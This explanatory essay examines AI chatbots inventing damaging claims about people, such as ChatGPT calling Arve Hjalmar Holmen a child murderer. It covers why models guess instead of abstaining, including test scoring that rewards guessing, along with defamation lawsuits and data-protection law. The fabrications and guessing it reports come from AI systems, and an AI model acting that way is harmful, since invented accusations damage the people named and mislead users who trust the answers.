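# Should AI models demand stronger evidence before making claims about private people?

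## The proposal, and why models say false things about people

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text from statistical patterns in the large body of writing they trained on. Much of that text is accurate, but models sometimes present a plausible false statement as fact, which researchers call a *hallucination*. A hallucination about a living person can amount to an accusation, and the person may lack the public standing to answer it.

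Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim in Norway with no public profile, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" According to Fortune (2025), it replied that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison, and that he had also tried to murder his third son. None of this had happened, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) notes that the reply correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. An employer or neighbour who checked those details might then have believed the rest. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen worries that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

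noyb is a European privacy group. In March 2025 it filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, relying on the duty in data protection law to keep personal data accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to adjust the model by further training, and it suggested a fine. By that time OpenAI had changed ChatGPT so that it searched the web when a user asked who someone was, and the murder story had disappeared from its answers about Holmen. noyb objected that the false data might still sit inside the model. No ruling on the complaint appears to have become public by early December 2026.

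### The graded rule

The graded rule is a proposal for preventing answers like the one Holmen received. Under this rule, the more a claim would hurt its subject if people believed it, the stronger the evidence a model should have before making it. The evidence should also be stronger the less prominent the subject is.

"Evidence" here can mean a probability of being right, or a kind of source, such as a court record or a newspaper report. The *evidence threshold* is the level of evidence the rule requires in a given case.

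The rule depends on two things that vary independently, how harmful the claim is and how prominent its subject is. A claim is harmful if it would damage its subject's reputation, safety, work or relationships if people believed it. Prominence is a matter of degree. Private people hold no public office, have no wide fame and have not chosen to enter a public controversy. Public figures have wide fame or public power. Between them are people who chose to take part in a single controversy, whom lawyers call limited-purpose public figures.

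The graded rule would treat two of noyb's complaints against OpenAI very differently. The first, in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Few people suffer much from a wrong birthday, and a public figure's real one is easy to look up, so the rule would require comparatively little evidence. Holmen's case combines a grave accusation with a subject about whom a reader can find almost nothing, so the rule would require the most. Cases where only harm or only obscurity is high are harder to rank. A false bribery accusation against a minister is very harmful but concerns a well-known person, while a wrong job title for a village baker does little harm but concerns an obscure one. The two-sentence statement doesn't establish which needs the higher threshold.

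The graded rule differs from a privacy rule, although both will often apply to the same question. Privacy rules withhold *true* information, such as a home address or a medical history, because releasing it would do harm. The graded rule is about how likely a claim is to be true. In Holmen's case, a strict privacy rule would have held back his home town and the details about his children, all of which were correct, while the graded rule would have stopped the false claim that he had been convicted of murder. If a reliable court record showed that a private person had a conviction, the graded rule could allow a model to report it, and any reason to withhold it would have to come from privacy.

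### Confidence, calibration and abstention

To apply any evidence threshold, a model needs a measure of its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. A researcher can ask the model to state its confidence, or can estimate it from the model's outputs, for instance by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back.

A model's confidence is useful only if it matches its accuracy, and this match is called *calibration*. When a good weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain about 80% of the time. Likewise, 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. Suppose a developer requires 95% confidence before a model accuses someone of a crime, but the model's answers at 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time. The model could then follow the rule, and three in ten of the accusations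 it made at that confidence level would still be false.

When its confidence is below the threshold, the model should *abstain*, which means replying "I don't know" or leaving out the doubtful claim and answering the rest. Either would have been enough in Holmen's case.

### Why models guess about obscure people

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the fullest account of why models produce falsehoods instead of abstaining. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading model that anyone could download, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading "03-07" as day and month), but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral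 dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a large collection of documents. The result is a *base model*. Some of what it must imitate follows a pattern, such as English spelling, and a model that has seen enough words rarely misspells a new one. But nothing about a person's name or occupation indicates their birthday, so a model can get it right only if the date was in the training text, preferably many times. Einstein's birthday appears often, while the birthday of someone who led a quiet life may appear once, perhaps in an obituary, or never.

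Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Call a fact a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data, and let *sr* be the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the base model's error rate satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The two middle terms soon become small. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, they take off about half a percentage point each, and the bound is roughly 19% minus δ. The authors' own gloss is simpler: if a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once, expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

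Facts that appear only once in the training data help predict a model's errors because they indicate how much the data left out. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and the share of single appearances estimates the chance that the next item will be new. A base model can only guess about facts missing from its training data, and most facts about private people's lives are missing.

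Ordinary pretraining keeps the term δ small, because a model that systematically gave too much or too little probability to its likelier statements could lower its training loss by rescaling those probabilities. The bound still applies when δ is small, so a base model that never erred on facts like these would have to be badly calibrated. A person who thinks every date is equally likely to be a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if forced to name a date, they will be wrong 364 times in 365.

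Models can avoid hallucinating if they aren't forced to answer, and the authors argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training, the second stage of training, turns a base model into an assistant and could teach it to abstain. They think it often fails to do so because of how developers test models.

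Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if it is a guess at a birthday, worth 1/365 of a point on average. As a result, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading rubric an admission of ignorance might still score below an answer containing hallucinations. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model in advance how confident it needs to be to answer.

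Web search helps only partly, because searches about private people will often find nothing conclusive, and a model trained under this scoring then still has the same incentive to guess.

This explains why a model would produce an answer about Holmen at all, but it explains less well why the answer was murder. The bound concerns arbitrary facts with many equally plausible answers. Murder doesn't fit that description because hardly anyone has killed their children, so a calibrated guess about a stranger ought to be something ordinary. Perhaps the full names of private people appear in writing disproportionately in crime reports, and a sentence introducing an unfamiliar Norwegian therefore resembles the start of one, but this is conjecture. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, it is unclear where the story came from, and in particular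 how correct family details came to be mixed into it.

The theory also counts every error equally, so a wrong birthday weighs as much as an invented conviction. Kalai and colleagues grant that an ideal penalty "might reflect likely real-world harms" but set the idea aside as impractical, because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The graded rule is an attempt to account for those harms, at least for claims about people, and it is difficult for the reasons they give.

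### The signal for a familiar name

The models whose internals researchers have examined distinguish between subjects they have facts about and subjects they don't. A model's ability to abstain at the right moments depends partly on this distinction.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) studied two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of separate signals, many of which people can interpret. Some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and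 the same signals worked for all four kinds of item. One "known" signal responded to "Michael Jordan", and an "unknown" one responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these signals affect behaviour, the researchers altered them while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" signal in the 2B model brought refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights reduced them sharply. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to generate false facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The team also found such signals in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The effects on refusal were similar but weaker in that model and in the larger Gemma model.

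A few months later, Anthropic used a different method to find a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model declines to answer by default. A circuit that pushes it to say it has too little information is on unless something switches it off, and a "known entity" signal does so when the question is about someone like Michael Jordan. The model declined to answer when asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model said quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

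The same thing can happen without a researcher intervening. Anthropic reports that the signal sometimes fires when a name is familiar but the model has no other facts about the person. The signal then overrides the model's default tendency not to answer, and the model produces something plausible but untrue.

If this holds generally, the risk is highest for people whose names occur often enough to seem familiar but have too few facts attached to them, such as someone in a handful of local news stories or someone who shares a name with a minor celebrity. Famous people are fairly safe because the model has learned facts about them, and a complete unknown may be fairly safe because nothing switches off the refusal, so the risk does not simply rise as prominence falls. Holmen may have been in the high-risk group, given that ChatGPT produced correct details about him, but nobody outside OpenAI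 can inspect the model that answered him. The experiments also used models much smaller or older than those now in service, and Ferrando tested names of basketball players rather than private people.

When a model applies the graded rule, its recognition of a name is poor evidence for a claim about that person. A signal tied to the particular answer would be more useful, and Ferrando and colleagues found a weak one. In the chat version of an earlier, similarly small Gemma model, a separate "uncertainty" signal, read just before the model answered, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones moderately well. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it ranked them in the right order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking a model directly worked badly, because the Gemma 2 models tended to say "yes" when asked whether they were sure they knew an item, even for items about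 which they had got every fact wrong.

### How often current models guess

The firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing in current models with a test called AA-Omniscience. The version in use in late 2026 has 3,000 open-ended questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Besides accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

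OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second in accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' late-October results put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at maximum effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. Some developers have evidently made guessing rare, so the higher rates reflect training choices more than limits on what is possible. Accuracy can also rise while guessing falls. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model gained 8 points in accuracy while its hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%.

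For claims about private people, the hallucination rate is the more relevant of the two numbers. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gets about 24 wrong and abstains on the other 16. If someone asked it 100 questions about the private life of a person who barely appears in its training data, it could correctly answer almost none of them, and at the same rate it would invent nearly 60 answers.

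The rate may well be different for questions about private people, because AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge across subject areas. Models might refuse more reliably when asked about an unfamiliar name than when asked an obscure chemistry question, and less reliably when the name is half-familiar. The test also doesn't weight errors by harm, so an invented date would count the same as an invented crime.

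## What defamation and data protection law already require

American libel law already requires public figures to prove more than private people, so a publisher can take more risks with a claim about a senator than with one about the senator's neighbour. European data protection law imposes the same duty of accuracy towards both, and English libel law applies a test of harm rather than fame. These rules predate chatbots, and courts in the United States and Germany are now working out how to apply them.

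### Sullivan and Gertz

For most of American history, a publisher who printed a damaging falsehood was liable even after taking care to get it right. The Supreme Court changed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had run an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that misstated several details of how the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public official must prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case. Three years later the Court extended the rule to public figures.

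*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) dealt with defamation of private people. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man shot dead by a policeman. The magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called Gertz a "Leninist" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The US Supreme Court classed him as a private individual and let the states decide how far to protect such people, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care over the facts.

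The Court gave two reasons for treating private people differently. The first was that officials and public figures usually have better access to the press and can answer a falsehood, while a private person's denial may reach nobody. The second, which the Court considered more important, was that public figures, unlike private people, have mostly chosen a role that attracts scrutiny and must accept some of the consequences.

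Under *Gertz*, a private person who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but needs to show actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without proof. The Court relaxed this requirement for matters of purely private concern in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), where a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm had filed for bankruptcy. A chatbot's answer to an employer who asks about a job applicant looks more like that credit report than like a newspaper advertisement, so the 1985 case may matter a good deal for private people.

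### Fault and probability

Both American standards measure how blameworthy the speaker was, while the graded rule concerns how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a reporter checks an accusation against two court documents that turn out to be expert forgeries. The accusation is false, but the reporter would probably owe no damages, having taken reasonable care. Another reporter who invents an accusation that happens to be true also owes none, because truth defeats a libel claim. The graded rule would have allowed the first accusation and stopped the second. It applies before anyone speaks, whereas a court examines how a claim came to be made after the claimant says it is false.

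In defamation law, the US Supreme Court has explained reckless disregard as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth. A model does roughly the same when it states an accusation in which it has little confidence.

American defamation law takes harm into account less explicitly than fame. Many states recognise *defamation per se*, under which claimants need not prove financial loss for kinds of falsehood that nearly always do damage, such as an accusation of a serious crime. Negligence also takes harm into account, since a reasonable person checks more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. The law therefore holds a newspaper that accuses a private person of murder to something close to the graded rule's highest threshold, although no court expresses it as a probability.

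### Whether the company is the speaker

A claimant must show that the company is responsible for the words before the question of fault arises. In the United States, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, an online service provider does not count as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. If a search for a person's name turns up a libellous blog post, the person can sue the blogger but has no claim against Google, as *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that now appear above many search results, are harder to fit under this rule because Google's own Gemini model writes them.

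Eugene Volokh, a law professor and senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argued in a podcast recorded in July (Hoover Institution, 2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. In his earlier article *Large Libel Models?* (2023), he argued that people read a chatbot's output as factual despite general warnings about errors. Under his analysis, a public figure would usually have to show that the company learned of a specific falsehood and let its system go on repeating it. A private person with provable losses could also argue that the company designed the system negligently, for instance by leaving out a check on whether the quotations it produces exist.

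That further option is the closest existing law comes to the graded rule. It would require a court to ask what precautions a careful developer takes before its model makes damaging claims about private people. Courts have not answered that question for a private person in any of the American cases so far.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a radio show and comments on gun rights. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to Inforrm, a British blog on media law, Riehl was the only known recipient and concluded the story was false before acting on it.

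Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court at first let the case continue, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* describes as giving no detailed explanation. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without trial for cases where the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. It gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters; Walters, whom the court regarded as a public figure, had proved neither actual malice nor ordinary negligence; and he could not show any recoverable damages.

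The first and third reasons depend on an unusually sceptical reader. The finding on negligence is more worrying for private people, because they would have to prove negligence and could fail even if many people had believed the story. But the ruling comes from a single trial court, which other courts need not follow, and it rests on the evidence Walters presented.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

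Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, did believe a false AI claim about the firm. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts, and former customers said they had read in Google search results that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the firm, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false ai generated claims*. Wolf River's executives tried and failed to correct the error with Google's tools, as Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports, and in March 2025 they filed a libel suit in a Minnesota state court.

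According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had assured them that the story was false. The complaint also alleges that none of the numerous sources Google's AI cited contained the accusation. The firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

No court has yet decided who is right. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the thirty-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh judges Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the firm appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real economic loss. If it is not a public figure, a jury may have to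 decide what counts as reasonable care by an AI developer.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who has led social media campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI products made between August and October of that year. The statements include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says that all of it is invented, including the sources the AI cited, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, and that case has since settled, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

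On 24 July 2026 the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). He assumed that Starbuck's allegations were true, as a court must at that stage, and asked only whether Starbuck could conceivably win. This is a lenient test even by American standards, since Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, while the federal courts require it to be plausible. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion and accepted for the time being that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling settles neither point.

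Both sides agreed that Starbuck was a public figure, but they disputed actual malice. Under Delaware law, a claimant must eventually show that the people in the company responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Starbuck relied mostly on the fact that he had notified Google. He had complained to it publicly in 2023 and 2024, and his letters reached its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams thought it possible that those letters had identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible people had done nothing. The case can now go to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

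Starbuck also relied on the AI's own statements. He says its output included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and of having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on these statements. Adams let the allegations stand because she could not rule them out without evidence. But the AI's statements are poor evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to its other users' conversations and can produce a precise figure by guessing.

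The need to find fault in a person could discourage developers from running the tests that the graded rule depends on. A model's low confidence in an accusation would not by itself show actual malice, even if an engineer could measure it clearly afterwards. But a developer whose tests had shown that most of its model's accusations against private people were false would have much more trouble pleading ignorance. Developers might therefore see testing as a legal risk, although a court could also treat a failure to test as negligence.

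### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene says that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Several of these answers were responses to the query "Jimmy Keene net worth". Each cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The model seems to have attributed parts of Hall's story to Keene rather than inventing one, and the citation made the false statement look well supported.

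Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologised each time. On 14 September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let the claim proceed on three of the four statements. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of his decision. Google had argued that users could check an overview against the page it linked to. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to, and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary.

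Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. It alleges that the overviews kept making false claims about him until late September 2026, including calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he counts as a limited public figure and so must prove actual malice. If the new allegations are true, three complaints and a lawsuit over sixteen months were not enough to stop the errors, which is evidence against relying on later correction instead of caution beforehand.

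### Two German courts

German courts have dealt more directly with the question of who is speaking. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted an interim injunction against Google at the request of a publishing house and its subsidiary. Searching for the company's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview containing claims that it lured customers into subscription traps and changed its names to avoid detection. Google's autocomplete suggested that search. The publishers said the AI had mixed in information about unrelated firms.

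Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and so became liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. It also produced bad customer reviews of the publisher to show that the accusations had some basis. The court held Google directly liable. It treated the overviews as Google's own content, so the exemptions that European law gives to hosting services and search engines did not apply. The court barred Google from repeating eight of the ten claims the publisher had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

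The judgment rested on three arguments, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them legally like search results would leave victims of machine-made falsehoods without a remedy, presumably because there would be no original author to sue. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an Oxford Law Blogs post by Vetrugno (2026), adds that earlier German judgments spared search engines from broad monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court saw no such need for an overview in addition to the links.

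*Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) counts two German courts that now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. One of them may be the Hamburg Regional Court, although its order dates from September 2025. The chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court barred Grok's developer, xAI, from repeating the claim, reasoning that xAI had adopted it as its own by letting the chatbot post it from an xAI account.

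These rulings are easier on claimants than American law in one respect. An injunction under German law requires a false and damaging statement for which the defendant is responsible, but the claimant need not prove negligence or malice. Like the graded rule, this test emphasizes whether the claim was true. However, both orders are interim and stop a statement without awarding compensation. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to the trade magazine Security Management, and no decision on an appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026.

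### Accuracy under the GDPR

Individuals in the European Union, unlike companies, can also bring claims under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Munich court did not apply the GDPR to the two publishers because it protects only natural persons. Holmen's complaint relies on the GDPR, which also applies in Norway.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purposes for which it uses the data. The article does not distinguish between public figures and private people, or between minor and serious errors, so the privacy group noyb could bring complaints under it about both a wrong birthday and an invented murder. It also sets no minimum accuracy rate, so it is unclear whether a model that is right about people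 95% of the time complies.

Other parts of European law include some grading by harm and fame. Article 24 of the GDPR requires organisations to match their precautions to the likelihood and severity of the risk to people. Fame matters when someone asks a search engine to remove a link from the results for their name. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine must remove a link if the person shows that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. Where the inaccuracy is less clear, the person's role in public life counts in weighing privacy against the public's right to know. In these removal requests, the first burden of proof falls on the person the claim is about, whereas the graded rule would put it on the model.

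Regulators have also not yet agreed on whether the model itself contains the inaccurate data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so a person's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. noyb's view is that false data may be stored in the model, which would make the remedy much more demanding because changing a model's weights is harder than filtering its answers.

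### Serious harm in England and Wales

Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. English law has no equivalent of *Sullivan*, and a defendant relying on truth must prove it. English law thus sets a minimum level of harm and largely ignores fame, while American law varies the standard of fault with the claimant's fame and gives less weight to harm. The graded rule takes both harm and fame into account.

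English defamation law requires a claimant to show serious harm that has happened or probably will. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that damaging words are not enough by themselves and that a statement's actual effect on its readers also matters. This could make it difficult for people to bring claims over what an AI says about them. Inforrm points out that answers vary from user to user and that perhaps only one person sees a given answer. If that person did not believe it, the claimant would struggle to show serious harm.

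Few people ask a chatbot about any one private person, so its claims about that person will usually reach a small audience. But those who ask may well be an employer, a landlord or a new partner, and one such reader who believes a claim can do more damage than a thousand strangers. English judges can take this into account. In *Lachaux*, the court gave weight to the fact that the articles had reached people who knew the claimant or might come to know him. The claimant still has to find those readers, however, and people who reject an applicant seldom say what they found out about them.

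### What a disclaimer does

AI companies commonly warn users that answers may contain mistakes, and they have relied heavily on these warnings in their defence. Courts have disagreed about how much weight to give the warnings.

The warnings helped OpenAI win in Georgia. Riehl had accepted terms that mentioned incorrect output and had seen several disclaimers. ChatGPT had also given him fictional answers before, and in this conversation it had told him that it could not provide what he wanted. Because the warnings were not the only evidence in OpenAI's favor, it is difficult to say how the court would have treated a user who had seen only a line of small print.

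Google cited that judgment in both Delaware and Illinois without success. Adams noted that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what the user had read, whereas she had no record of which disclaimer Google had shown to whom. She left open whether a warning stops a reasonable reader from believing an answer and whether it shows that the company lacked malice. Durkin treated it as disputed whether a disclaimer existed, since Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed none. He went further in distinguishing the products, reasoning that someone who asks a chatbot to draft or summarise something, and sees many signs of error, is in a different position from someone who types a question into a search engine to get facts.

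The Munich court was the least receptive. According to the Oxford Law Blogs post, it found that users had no duty to verify an overview that read as a self-contained answer and carried no visible warning of unreliability. A company could still argue that a prominent warning would have made a difference. Data protection authorities have given that argument less support. In 2024 the EU authorities' task force on ChatGPT concluded that telling users about possible errors is useful for transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

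A company relying on warnings would be safest with specific ones, such as a note that a particular accusation has no source. A uniform notice under every answer doesn't help readers tell an accurate date from an invented conviction. It also doesn't reach people who hear the accusation second-hand, as Holmen's neighbours might have.

### The missing private claimant

Almost none of these claimants are private people. Walters and Starbuck are public figures, and Keene is apparently a limited-purpose public figure. A court may find that Wolf River is not a public figure, but it is the largest solar contractor in its state, according to Deccan Herald. The Munich claimants are publishing companies, and Campact is a campaign group. Only Holmen is clearly a private individual, and he has a complaint before a regulator rather than a judgment.

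This is probably because a person who wants to sue has to discover what a chatbot tells other people, find someone who read it, and pay a lawyer, all of which are easier for public figures and companies. Starbuck's experience supports the first reason in *Gertz*. After he tagged Google's chief executive in a post on X in December 2023, a Google employee contacted him the same day. The Munich publishers sent a lawyer's letter by post and email and received an email directing them to an online form. Someone with neither followers nor a lawyer would have only the form. But Starbuck's access did not end the false statements, so the ability to answer back may protect people less from AI systems than it did from newspapers.

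Several questions that matter most to the graded rule therefore remain open. No court has decided, in a case brought by a private person, what care a developer must take before its model makes an accusation, or whether a developer is negligent if it could have trained the model to abstain but did not. It is also uncertain whether a private person can recover damages for a falsehood the company did not know about. The American cases that have survived so far rely heavily on complaints that the company ignored, and a private person who doesn't know about an accusation cannot complain about it.

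## Deciding whether the rule is justified

A developer could adopt the graded rule even if no court required it, so the rule needs a justification apart from the law. Most people would agree that a damaging claim needs better evidence than a harmless one, and philosophers of science have explained why. It is less obvious why a claim about an unknown person should need better evidence than the same claim about a celebrity.

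### Weighing two kinds of error

No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must first decide that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this decision is partly moral, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should require much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

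Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* sets out Hempel's four possible outcomes: accepting a truth, rejecting a falsehood, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth. With any given test, a stricter standard produces fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, and only a better test can reduce both.

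Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain man has a criminal record. The chatbot can err by inventing a conviction or by omitting a real one. Raising its evidence threshold makes inventions rarer but omissions more common. Inventing a murder conviction is usually much worse than omitting a real one, whereas giving a wrong job title is only slightly worse than giving none. This difference is the basic argument for setting the threshold according to harm.

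Douglas stresses that moral values play only an indirect role here. The consequences of a horrible accusation affect how much doubt a speaker should tolerate before making it, but the fact that it is horrible is not evidence for or against it.

Rudner's critics replied that scientists could report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, so scientists still have to accept a hypothesis and face the same problem. That inference is hasty, since it may matter very little whether the true figure is 78% or 82%. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that the argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative,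 and that scientists make many choices in their work that nobody else sees. A chatbot's user is in a similar position, because the answer gives little sign of what else the model might have written.

Reporting a probability also works badly when the claim is about a person. If ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen's neighbours that there was a 30% chance he had murdered his sons, they would have treated him differently. A hedged accusation is still harmful, so the graded rule has to cover it too.

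### Beliefs about people

Some philosophers go further and argue that moral stakes affect whether a belief is justified, even if the believer never voices it. They call this view *moral encroachment*. Their standard example is a party that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few black members and nearly all its attendants were black, so the odds favoured her assumption, but she still seems to have done something wrong in making it.

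Bolinger argues in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* that the woman's mistake was one of reasoning as well as manners. On this account, accepting a claim means no longer considering that it might be false. People may do this if the remaining doubt would make no difference to what they should do, or if they have the kind of evidence that entitles them to dismiss it. The woman met neither condition. The attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so a moment's doubt would have led her to ask someone else.

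Bolinger also discusses an event where 500 people are in the stands but only 25 have paid. Alfred, a spectator, is 95% likely to have got in without paying, but fining him on that basis alone seems wrong. Similarly, a court should not blame a bus company for an accident merely because it runs 90% of the town's buses. If two companies ran equal numbers of buses, though, testimony from an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time would seem to be enough to blame one of them. The testimony gives a lower probability than the 90% figure, but it is better grounds for a judgment about this particular bus.

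This matters for language models because their confidence may come from what is usually true of people in similar texts. If 95% of the men named in a certain kind of article have criminal convictions, a well-calibrated model could be 95% confident that a particular man does, without any information specific to him. A rule requiring only 95% confidence would permit the accusation. For serious accusations, Bolinger's cases support also requiring a source about the particular person, such as a court record.

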